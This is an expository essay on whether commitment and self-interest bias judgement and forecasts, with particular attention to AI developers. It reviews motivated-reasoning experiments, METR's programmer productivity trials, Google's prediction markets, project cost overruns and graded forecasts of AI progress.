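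Accounts of this research often merge three findings. People may check unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence (*stricter scrutiny*), come to believe something that favours their own side (*biased private belief*), or say something that favours their side, whatever they believe (*biased public statement*). Suppose a model fails a safety test. An engineer applies stricter scrutiny if she reruns the test but would have accepted a pass without question. If she then sincerely thinks the model is safer than the evidence suggests, her private belief is biased. If she thinks it is dangerous but writes that it is safe, only her statement is biased. A person can criticise an unwelcome study in detail and still change her mind because of it, so evidence of stricter scrutiny is not evidence of biased belief.

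### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) reported the best-known experiment of this kind. They surveyed 151 Stanford students about the death penalty and chose 48 with firm views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The studies used different methods, and the researchers varied which method went with which result, so that neither side always had the better study. The students first saw a card with the result, then a card with the details and some criticisms. They rated each study, and the change in their own views, on scales from −8 to 8.

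Guess and Coppock (2020) included an exact copy of this procedure in a 2014 online experiment with 118 people. The first two rows of the table give each group's rating of the study that found deterrence minus its rating of the study that found none.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well conducted | +3.1 | −1.8 | +3.2 | −2.8 |
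| How convincing | +3.2 | −2.2 | +4.1 | −2.2 |
| Self-reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |

Both groups thought the study that agreed with them was better, and this result has held up well. Lord and his colleagues drew a bolder conclusion from the last row, that mixed evidence drives opponents further apart. Psychologists call this *attitude polarisation*, and it would make arguments about AI risk harder to settle with more tests.

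The evidence for polarisation is much weaker. The students had reported how far their own views had moved, and people are poor judges of that. Other researchers instead measured opinions before and after the reading. According to Guess and Coppock, none of the replications that used this measure found polarisation. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, found that people's ratings of essays were substantially biased, and observed polarisation when people reported their own change. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real polarisation happens but is infrequent. They also argued that thinking about the subject may be enough to produce the shift, whatever the evidence.

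Every student in the 1979 experiment read both studies, so there was no control group to show how students who had read something else would have answered. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. Supporters and opponents both moved their views in the direction of the evidence they received. Guess and Coppock could therefore reproduce the pattern of the 1979 results, with even larger self-reported changes, and still reject that experiment's conclusion.

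Later work mostly agrees with them. *Confronting Core Issues*, a political science paper on polarisation, cites a study of more than 50 political claims in which corrections made people's beliefs more accurate. Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* describes an experiment with 518 policy professionals, including congressional staff, journalists and lawyers, that tested the effect of a newspaper article arguing for a flat tax. On a seven-point scale, the article raised support by about 0.5 points among Republicans and 0.3 among Democrats, although the change among Democrats could be due to chance. Less than half of the effect remained ten days later. Coppock argues that theorists who predict that people will move away from unwelcome arguments confuse dislike of a message with its effect on opinion.

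### When scientists do the rating

Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, ran an experiment with 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences, then surveyed practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy about extrasensory perception. Both the students and the scientists rated research reports more highly when the findings agreed with their beliefs. Among the students, the effect was larger for those with stronger beliefs. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, studied 94 people who had stated what they expected a study to show before they read it. Participants rated the study's methods more favourably if it had confirmed their belief.

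Koehler pointed out that these ratings may be defensible. Suppose a scientist is 90% sure of a theory. Half of the studies in her field are sound and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half are flawed and right only half the time. If a study contradicts her theory, Bayes' rule gives a 74% chance that it is flawed. If a study supports her theory, the chance is only 38%. She is therefore justified in rating the contradicting study lower, even before reading its methods.

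But she should also become less sure of her theory. In this example, the contrary study should reduce her confidence from 90% to 79%, and a supporting study of the same kind should then return it to 90%. If her confidence rises after reading such a balanced pair, she has made an error. Harsh ratings, which are all Koehler measured, are compatible with good reasoning.

Ratings also don't show whether people looked harder for faults. Edwards and Smith (1996) tested this by recording how long people spent on arguments and what they thought while reading. People spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs and raised more objections to them. In an experiment by Ditto and Lopez (1992), people tested their saliva with a paper strip that they thought would reveal an enzyme deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who had been told that an unchanged strip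 meant illness took longer to accept the result than those told it meant health, and they were more likely to repeat the test.

### Litigants and auditors

The students in the death penalty experiment already held views on the subject. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer assigned people a side instead. They formed 94 pairs of students and had each pair negotiate over a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both read the same 27 pages of testimony, police reports and maps. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed what a judge had awarded, and earned a small bonus if the guess was within $5,000 of the actual award.

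The researchers also varied when the students learned their roles. Among students who knew their role before reading, those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $18,500 higher than those playing the driver. Among those who learned it only after reading, the gap was about $6,900. Most of the bias must therefore have arisen during the reading. It was also costly, because pairs who failed to settle had to pay legal costs, and 28% of the pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle, against 6% of the others.

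This is strong evidence that the participants' private beliefs were biased. The other side never saw their guesses, so exaggerating could not help them bargain, and they earned a bonus for accuracy. But the bonus was only a dollar, and the participants were students. Babcock and Loewenstein, with Xianghong Wang, later studied real pay disputes in Pennsylvania schools. They asked unions and school boards to name comparable districts. The districts the unions named paid teachers about $700 a year more on average than those the boards named. That fits the laboratory result, though union officials might also have chosen districts they thought would help them bargain.

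In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman asked whether professional advisers believe the biased opinions they give. Participants in their experiments valued a company that was up for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played auditors working for one of them. The auditors gave a valuation for others to see and a private estimate, and the researchers paid them more the closer the private estimate came to the view of impartial experts.

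The auditors' private estimates also leaned towards their clients, even though the auditors were paid for accuracy, which suggests that they were not merely trying to please the client while knowing the right answer. In a 2002 account of this research, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore reported that the sellers' auditors privately valued the company 30% higher than the buyers' auditors did. Most of the participants were students playing the role of auditor. The 2002 account also describes a study of full-time auditors, who were more willing to approve a company's accounts when they imagined working for the company than when they imagined working for an outside investor.

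Paying people for accurate answers given in private is a way to tell sincere mistakes from misstatements, a distinction left unresolved for the Indian bankers and the shuttle managers. But the order of the questions matters, because someone who has just defended a number in public may repeat it in private to stay consistent.

### Failed choices and late theses

An organisation's members usually choose their projects, and Barry Staw's 1976 experiment tested how responsibility for a bad choice affects the next one. Staw had 240 business students play a company executive. Some chose which of two product divisions would receive $10 million for research, while others learned that someone else had made the choice. They all then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million, compared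 with about $9 million from those who had inherited the bad choice.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection*, repeated this with 365 Polish speakers and found no such effect. Their participants put more money into the division that was doing better. The sample was larger than Staw's, but the researchers left out a step in which those responsible for the first choice wrote a short justification of it. They dropped this step because Staw's hypothesis did not require it. If people become committed by writing the justification, its absence could explain why the study found no effect.

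Białek and his colleagues also list earlier attempts with mixed results. Researchers saw escalation in simulated management decisions but not in a marketing setting, and among German but not Chinese participants. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment (2025)* found partial support for Staw. Some people probably escalate in some conditions, but nobody has established which conditions are necessary. Staw also measured spending rather than belief, and a student might put $13 million into a failing division because she expected it to recover or because she did not want to look inconsistent.

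Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) studied forecasts directly in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. The students also estimated how long the work would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and even that estimate averaged only 49 days. People asked to think aloud while predicting talked mostly about their plans and seldom about how long similar work had taken them before.

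The finding that people underestimate the time long projects take has held up well, though they often overestimate it for short tasks. This makes commitment bias harder to show in a company, because the students took over 50% longer than they predicted even though they had no investors to please and had made no public promises. Ordinary planning error may fully explain why an AI developer delivers a capability a year late. A critic would need to show that the developer's forecasts were worse than those of people with equally detailed plans but less at stake.

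### Programmers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran in early 2025, in which people misjudged AI itself. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who maintained large, mature software projects and had worked on them for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, an AI code editor, with leading models of the time.

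The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%. After the trial, they still believed that AI had reduced it by 20%.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' own forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| **Measured, early 2025** | **+19%** (95% interval +2% to +39%) |
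| **Measured from August 2025, returning programmers** | **−18%** (−38% to +9%) |
| **Measured from August 2025, new programmers** | **−4%** (−15% to +9%) |

Tasks that the programmers expected to take longer generally did, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had predicted the largest savings. They knew which tasks suited AI better but were too optimistic about its average effect. Becker and colleagues think this optimism contributed to the slowdown, because the programmers kept using AI where it did not help. They also blame the models' unreliability (the programmers accepted less than 44% of their suggestions) and the programmers' unusual familiarity with their own code.

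This was a biased private belief, but the trial does not show that commitment caused it. Economists and machine-learning experts had different reasons to care about AI, yet their average forecasts differed by only one percentage point. If a professional stake in AI had caused the error, the machine-learning experts should have been clearly more optimistic. Both groups also earned more for accurate forecasts. A shared impression from demonstrations and benchmark scores would explain the result better, as might the feeling that work is going quickly when it takes less effort.

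METR had warned against generalising the slowdown from 16 programmers, and it called people's poor estimates of their own speed-up a much more robust lesson (METR, 2025). A second trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

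METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Suppose AI halves the time for a third of a programmer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the tasks are equally long, AI saves her about 17% overall, but if she keeps the tasks it speeds up out of the trial, the researchers will measure no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged others. Some participants worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made their recorded times less reliable.

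METR therefore thinks that its new estimate is probably a lower bound and that AI was speeding programmers up by early 2026. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment (2026)*, an outside analysis of the same data, estimates a time saving of around 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and people. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favoured AI, to see how much of a speedup those gaps could hide.

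Between the trials, programmers took up agents that carry out whole tasks, such as Claude Code and Codex. The participants, the pay and people's willingness to work without AI also changed, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference came from better models. The programmers' optimism in 2025 may have been closer to the truth a year later, which would mean they were roughly right about where the technology was going even though they were wrong about their own work.

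### Asking the staff

An AI company can survey its researchers to estimate how much its models speed up their work, and can easily repeat the survey with each new model. According to METR (2026), Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people for its reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and polled 130 on Slack for its report on Mythos. The 2025 trial is a reason for caution about such surveys, because people who had just done the work misjudged the effect by nearly 40 percentage points.

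An error of this kind also distorts capability forecasts. Suppose staff say AI has doubled their output, when the true gain is 30%. A planner who believes them will expect two years' worth of research in the next twelve months and get less than sixteen months' worth. She will expect new capabilities, including dangerous ones, sooner than they arrive, so the company would exaggerate a threat as well as its own progress.

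A METR survey of 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, suggests that people's estimates of how AI has changed their work depend heavily on wording. In the survey, run between February and April 2026, the median reported gain was threefold in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of the work, depending on the question. For example, a researcher might spend four days on ordinary work without AI and a fifth using AI to build charts that would have taken her eleven days by hand. She has then done fifteen days' work in five, a threefold gain in speed. But she would never have spent eleven days on the charts, and if they are worth no more than a day of her ordinary work, she has produced no extra value.

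Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could see the public work of only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer.

METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR tentatively prefers the explanation that they know about the 2025 trial and adjust their answers for it. It also says they may have overreacted to the trial, or may do work that suits AI less well. METR had become well known for finding that AI slowed programmers down, so its staff also had a reason to expect low numbers. Either better judgement or commitment to an earlier result could explain their answers, and the survey has no objective measure of productivity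 to help tell which.

METR advises AI companies to define the question carefully and to ask managers or productivity researchers about the productivity gains of people in their company. Managers can compare several people's output, which an individual cannot do. But if MacKenzie's certainty trough applies, managers may be surer of the tools than the engineers who see them fail. A company could ask both groups separately and check their answers against a sample of timed work.

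### What a laboratory leaves out

Few of these participants had to answer to a boss for their judgements. In a company, an analyst's estimate goes to a manager who may have promised a different answer. Hierarchy could widen the gap between what people believe and what they report, or narrow it if managers ask for the reasons behind convenient estimates.

Careers also raise the stakes. Babcock's students could earn a dollar for an accurate guess, while a researcher at an AI company may own shares that would gain far more than that in value if the company's forecasts came true. This is a reason to expect more bias than in the laboratory. But professionals can also lose their reputation by being wrong, and some have years of practice at making such judgements, which could reduce bias. The programmers in METR's trial still made a large error, although they were experienced and doing their usual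 work.

Most experiments end within an hour or two, and Staw's students read five years of business results on a single page. The thesis students learned within two months that they were wrong. Real forecasters may wait years for an answer, and someone who predicts AGI by 2035 may have changed jobs long before finding out. During that time forecasters can explain away one disappointment after another or gradually correct themselves, and a short experiment cannot show which they will do.

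Participants also usually answer alone. In an organisation, a colleague with the opposite view can point out the weak step in an argument, as the Army and Navy could in the missile estimates. But if everyone joined because they share a belief, discussion may only make them more certain. An experiment on individuals cannot measure either effect, so its results cannot be used to predict how biased a whole company will be.

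No published experiment appears to have tested how AI developers' own forecasters judge evidence for and against their employer's position. Becker and colleagues came closest with a survey of 54 machine-learning experts that included staff of leading AI companies, but the published results are not split by employer, and the question was about programmers elsewhere. METR says it would like to repeat its survey inside the major companies, although a survey without a measured outcome would not establish bias. Researchers could learn more by giving the same test results on an unnamed model to staff at a company that publishes its weights and staff at one that sells access. They would tell half of each group that the model was their employer's and the other half that it was a rival's, then pay the participants whose private estimates came closest to a later measurement.

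## Forecasts checked against outcomes, in companies, large projects and AI

METR's trial measured how far 16 programmers misjudged their own speed, but it could not show how forecasters inside a company perform over several years. Researchers need hundreds of forecasts with known outcomes to measure that, preferably from people with different interests in the answer. Google, several governments and the stockbroking industry have produced such records. The records for AI are shorter, and most do not include the forecasters' employers.

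### Betting on Google's deadlines

Between April 2005 and September 2007, Google let its employees bet play money on questions about the business, such as whether a product would launch on time or how many people would use Gmail. In a *prediction market* like this, people trade contracts that pay one unit if a stated outcome happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 0.6 implies a probability of about 60%, so researchers can calculate the average difference between price and outcome, p − o. Nearly 1,500 employees traded in 270 markets. Google converted their winnings into raffle tickets for $10,000 of prizes each quarter, which gave traders a small financial incentive to be accurate.

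Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that Google employees overpriced outcomes good for the company by about 10 percentage points. On questions with two possible answers, the one better for Google traded at an average of 46% but came true only about 20% of the time. Google's share price more than tripled over the period, so the company had not simply had a run of bad luck.

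Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, found that traders' bias depended on what they were forecasting. In bets on whether projects would finish on schedule, traders overpriced on-time completion by about 24 points. Their forecasts of demand for Google's products showed no clear bias. They were about 11 points too pessimistic about outside news that mattered to Google, such as a competitor's plans.

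Employees may have bet on their own projects to impress their managers, since Google displayed the prices on its internal home page. But the optimistic bias was about 4 points larger after a day on which Google's shares rose by 2%, and this effect soon disappeared. Employees trying to impress their managers had no obvious reason to try harder after the shares rose, so some of the optimism was probably sincere.

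At Google, the newest employees were the most optimistic, and most of them had come straight from university. If the company had gradually talked its staff into optimism, the longest-serving employees should have been the most optimistic. Self-selection may have brought in enthusiasts, but they seem to have become more realistic with experience. Google advised teams to set quarterly goals that they would meet about 65% of the time. A recruit who mistook these goals for forecasts would have bet too optimistically until she had seen teams miss a few.

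People working on a project, and their friends, also bet optimistically on it, but they made only 10% of trades. Experienced programmers at headquarters, who also knew the business well but had less to defend, were less optimistic and made more profit. By the end of the period the bias had essentially disappeared, partly because traders learned and partly because those who kept losing stopped trading. A market can become accurate in this way even if the people running the late projects stay just as optimistic.

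Cowgill and Zitzewitz also compared market prices with expert forecasts at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a maker of basic materials. At Ford, the market's average squared error in forecasting weekly car sales was 26% lower than the official forecaster's, although a difference that large could have arisen by chance about one time in ten. The reduction was 27% at Google and 8% to 9% at Koch. Squaring makes these gains look bigger, since a 26% lower squared error means a typical miss is only about 14% smaller. Google's experts were product managers whom the organisers had asked to divide the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges, and they may not have tried as hard as Ford's forecaster. Cowgill had helped create Google's markets when he worked there, so he had some reason to hope they would do well.

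Koch's markets showed almost no optimism. Its employees bet on outside events such as commodity prices and elections, whereas Google's staff were too hopeful mainly about work that they or their colleagues controlled. Ford's staff likewise overestimated how much focus groups would like new car features, though those markets ran for only 15 days. Working for a company does not seem to make people optimistic about everything. An AI developer's forecast for its own next model is much more like Google employees' forecasts of their company's deadlines than Koch employees' forecasts of commodity prices.

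### Railways that cost more than their promoters said

Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compiled the best-known record of cost forecasts in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002). They compared the final costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries with the estimates governments had when they decided to build. Nearly nine in ten projects cost more than estimated, and estimates had not improved in 70 years. After adjusting for inflation, the average overrun was about 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

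Flyvbjerg and his colleagues concluded that the best explanation for low cost forecasts was lying. They argued that honest mistakes would fall on both sides of the true cost, and that forecasters would learn from them. But a promoter who gives a low figure wins approval, and the railway is half built by the time the real cost is known. In earlier interviews, some transport planners and consultants told the American planning scholar Martin Wachs that they had changed forecasts because their superiors wanted different numbers.

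But honest people can also make forecasts that consistently err in one direction. The psychology students who finished their theses three weeks late had no project to promote. A promoter may build only one railway in her career, so the lack of improvement in forecasts over 70 years does not show that any individual refused to learn.

In *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013), Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau raised the subtler objection that choosing between honest estimates can produce overruns by itself. Suppose five cities each propose a line that will cost $100 million. Their estimates are unbiased but vary, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and the government funds the line with the lowest estimate. The lowest of five such estimates averages about $77 million, so the chosen line will typically cost about 30% more than its promoter said, although nobody has been dishonest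 or optimistic. The other four estimates were mostly too high, but nobody finds out because those lines are never built.

Flyvbjerg later gave more weight to sincere optimism, and suggested that deliberate understatement becomes the main cause where political pressure is strong. A 2005 study by him and his colleagues gives that view some support. It found that new railways carried on average about half the passengers forecast, while new roads carried slightly more traffic than forecast. General optimism among planners would not explain the difference, but rail promoters had more reason to exaggerate because they were competing for scarce public money. Eliasson and Fosgerau could reply that a government that funds the most promising lines will again select the most inflated forecasts.

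Investors in AI face the same difficulty. If they fund whichever of five companies promises the most capability for the money, that company will probably disappoint them, even if all five made honest and unbiased estimates. An outsider who later studies only the funded company will find that its forecast was too optimistic and that it profited from that forecast. She would also need the other four companies' forecasts to judge whether the funded company's interest caused the error.

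### Analysts whose optimism was good for their careers

Stockbrokers employ analysts to forecast companies' earnings. The brokers make money when clients trade, and some also help companies to sell new shares, so they have a reason to prefer optimistic forecasts. Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik's *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003) followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage houses from 1983 to 2000. Accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm, but among analysts of similar accuracy, those who were more optimistic than their peers also had better careers. Accuracy counted for less and optimism for more when analysts covered companies whose shares their employer had helped to sell, and during the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

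These career records show what employers rewarded, but not whether the analysts believed their forecasts. Promotion can bias a firm's forecasts without any analyst changing their mind. Suppose half of a firm's analysts always forecast 5% too high and the other half 5% too low. The two groups are equally accurate, and their errors cancel out. If the firm promotes 30% of the optimists and 10% of the pessimists, three-quarters of its senior analysts will be optimists, and their average forecast will be 2.5% too high. An AI company could become biased in the same way if it promoted the researchers who were most confident in its plans. No comparable study of careers inside AI companies appears to exist.

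### What researchers expected in 2016

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing good computer code. Levermore (2023) scored the median answers six and a half years later. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and judged that ten were. Their average error was therefore about −0.03, which is close to no bias. Making every date 1.5 times later or 1.5 times earlier would have worsened their Brier score.

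The researchers scored 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. Someone who knew that ten of the 32 tasks would become feasible, but not which ones, could have given each a 31% chance and also scored about 0.21. So the researchers judged the overall pace well, but their views about particular tasks did little to improve their score. They underestimated progress in writing and coding and overestimated it in games and robotics. They may deserve a slightly better score, because Levermore rounded their probabilities down to the nearest figure they had given. He also had to judge which tasks counted as done, and thought the true number could be anywhere from seven to 15.

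Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* praises the researchers' forecasts because only one task, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% confidence range, but a second survey in 2022 undercuts that praise. The answers also depended heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked in which year machines would have an even chance of matching people at everything, the median answer was 40 years away. When it asked for the probability that this would happen within 40 years, the median was 30%. This 20-point difference from wording alone is twice the optimism bias that economists found at Google. The published scores use the median of all respondents, so they can't be used to compare company researchers with academics.

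### A hopeful and frightened crowd

At the end of 2024 AI Digest, a website that explains AI to the public, invited its readers to forecast the coming year, and 421 people did. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. They had recruited themselves from social media and a newsletter. If belief in fast and dangerous progress biases forecasts, this group should have forecast too much of both. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results:

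| Question | Starting point | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, ordinary computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
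| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The crowd's forecasts were too low for hacking, computer use and revenue, and too high for software repair and public concern. Part of the revenue error came from the starting point, which used an August figure for OpenAI. The three companies' true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion.

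Flaws in the test may explain the missed forecast on software repair as much as the forecasters' judgement does. Epoch AI had doubted that faulty questions were holding scores down. But in February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 difficult problems it had checked rejected some correct solutions. These make up about 16% of the whole test, so a model that had not already seen the answers would probably not have scored much above 84%.

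Participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a rise for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These alarmed forecasters therefore underestimated the danger as OpenAI assessed it. Their probabilities were too low by an average of 48 percentage points, though three ratings by one company are very little evidence.

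Epoch AI guesses that the error on hacking arose because several participants expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores, reasoning that a model good at hacking would attract unwelcome scrutiny. The companies published them anyway. In this case, assuming that a company's interest would decide what it disclosed made the forecasts worse.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same on forecasts one year ahead as those who expected them later. That counts against the idea that a belief in short timelines distorts such forecasts. About three-quarters of the participants reported some professional or academic experience of AI, but the published results are not broken down by employer, so comparing laboratory staff with outsiders would require the individual answers.

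### A panel of experts that was too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked a panel of AI specialists new questions every month since June 2025. The panel's 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Members of the public answer the same questions, as do *superforecasters*, people whose forecasts in earlier contests were exceptionally accurate. The institute pays more for better forecasts, which gives participants a reason to say what they believe.

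In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score any AI system would achieve on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the results came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 62%, so luck may have helped. But the experts were forecasting the best score, which can no longer be lower than 33%.

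The same panel's median expert had forecast that AI would reach 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public had forecast 50%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the test, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The figures are not directly comparable, because the panel's question concerned the three easier tiers and Epoch had corrected errors in many of the problems in the meantime. Still, a system that solved almost all of the hardest problems could probably solve three-quarters of the easier ones.

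In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute also found that both subject experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, published an analysis of an AI forecasting tournament whose participants had underestimated scores on AI tests but overestimated other measures, such as the growth of computing power.

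Murphy and colleagues come closest to comparing forecasts by employer. Experts in industry, academia and policy gave similar forecasts, and the small differences between them were rarely statistically significant. If working in AI gave people a strong reason to predict rapid progress, the industry group should have predicted noticeably faster progress than the others. But that group includes staff at many well-funded AI companies as well as people who build the most advanced models, and the published comparison does not separate them by company. Only 57 of the 1,640 people on the industry list (3.5%) took part, compared with 11% of the policy list. The researchers adjusted for differences such as these, but they could not correct for people declining to take part because of their views.

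The leaders of the largest AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than the median expert on the panel surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, who put AGI at 2050. That survey used a demanding definition of AGI, and the 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. It is too early to check either prediction against outcomes.

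The institute also reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of "rapid" progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that the experts had instead estimated what percentage of panellists would choose that scenario in 2030. An expert certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The objection is sound, so the 23% figure should not be used to compare experts with company leaders.

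### Predictions by people with something to gain

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic sells an AI system that writes code. The forecaster jessicata, who grades public predictions about AI each year on the forum LessWrong, judged this one false "in the relevant sense" when the six months ended.

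Readers disagreed about what Amodei's prediction meant. A simple script can produce any number of useless lines, so a share of all the code written in the world would mean little. One reader thought he meant economically useful code. The reading that suits him best is probably the share of Anthropic's own code. Fourteen months after the prediction, Anthropic put that share at over 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, though The Decoder's headline gave over 90%. So even at the company with the most reason to use Claude, the change took more than twice as long as Amodei had predicted. But the share had been in the low single digits at the start of 2025, so a prediction of little change would have been less accurate than his.

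Other people with a stake in AI have done better. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. By then METR had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and requires the model to succeed only half the time. By that standard, which is lenient for a full day's work, Schrittwieser was right and slightly cautious. By contrast, Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and jessicata rated that prediction mostly false.

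Scepticism about AI can also be a commitment. In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the interviewer Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it. Within about a year, OpenAI's models could correctly answer a question about what happens to the object.

LeCun also offered a mathematical argument. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability e of making the answer irretrievably wrong, an answer of n tokens has a probability (1 − e)^n of being right. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. The formula is correct, but it assumes that a model cannot notice and repair a mistake, which models that complete 16-hour tasks must often do.

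It is unclear which interest would have misled him. His employer, Meta, was spending heavily on language models, so it had a reason to want him to be wrong. His own research was on a rival approach, and in late 2025 he left to start a company based on it. That new company cannot explain what he said in 2022, but his years of work on the approach might. His broader claim, that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, is still unresolved, and he repeated it in September 2026. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another prominent critic of language models, predicted that no system would complete more than four of a list of tasks by the end of 2025, and jessicata judged his prediction correct.

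Most of the predictions for 2025 that jessicata collected turned out too high, which seems to contradict the surveys. She suspects this is because people who expect an uneventful year seldom announce it. Surveys also collect answers from cautious people. Critics may therefore conclude that the field exaggerates or that it is too timid, depending on whether they rely on famous predictions or on surveys of test scores. Neither kind of evidence measures how commitment affects a person's forecasts.

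### When the forecaster keeps the score

The investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions, which the next year's edition grades. Through 2026 it had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count as misses and 67% if they count as hits. For the ten predictions made in 2025, the range is wider, from 20% to 70%, because half of them were partial hits. The report publishes a reason for each grade, so readers can dispute the grading. It does not attach probabilities to its predictions, so readers cannot tell whether a 48% success rate is good.

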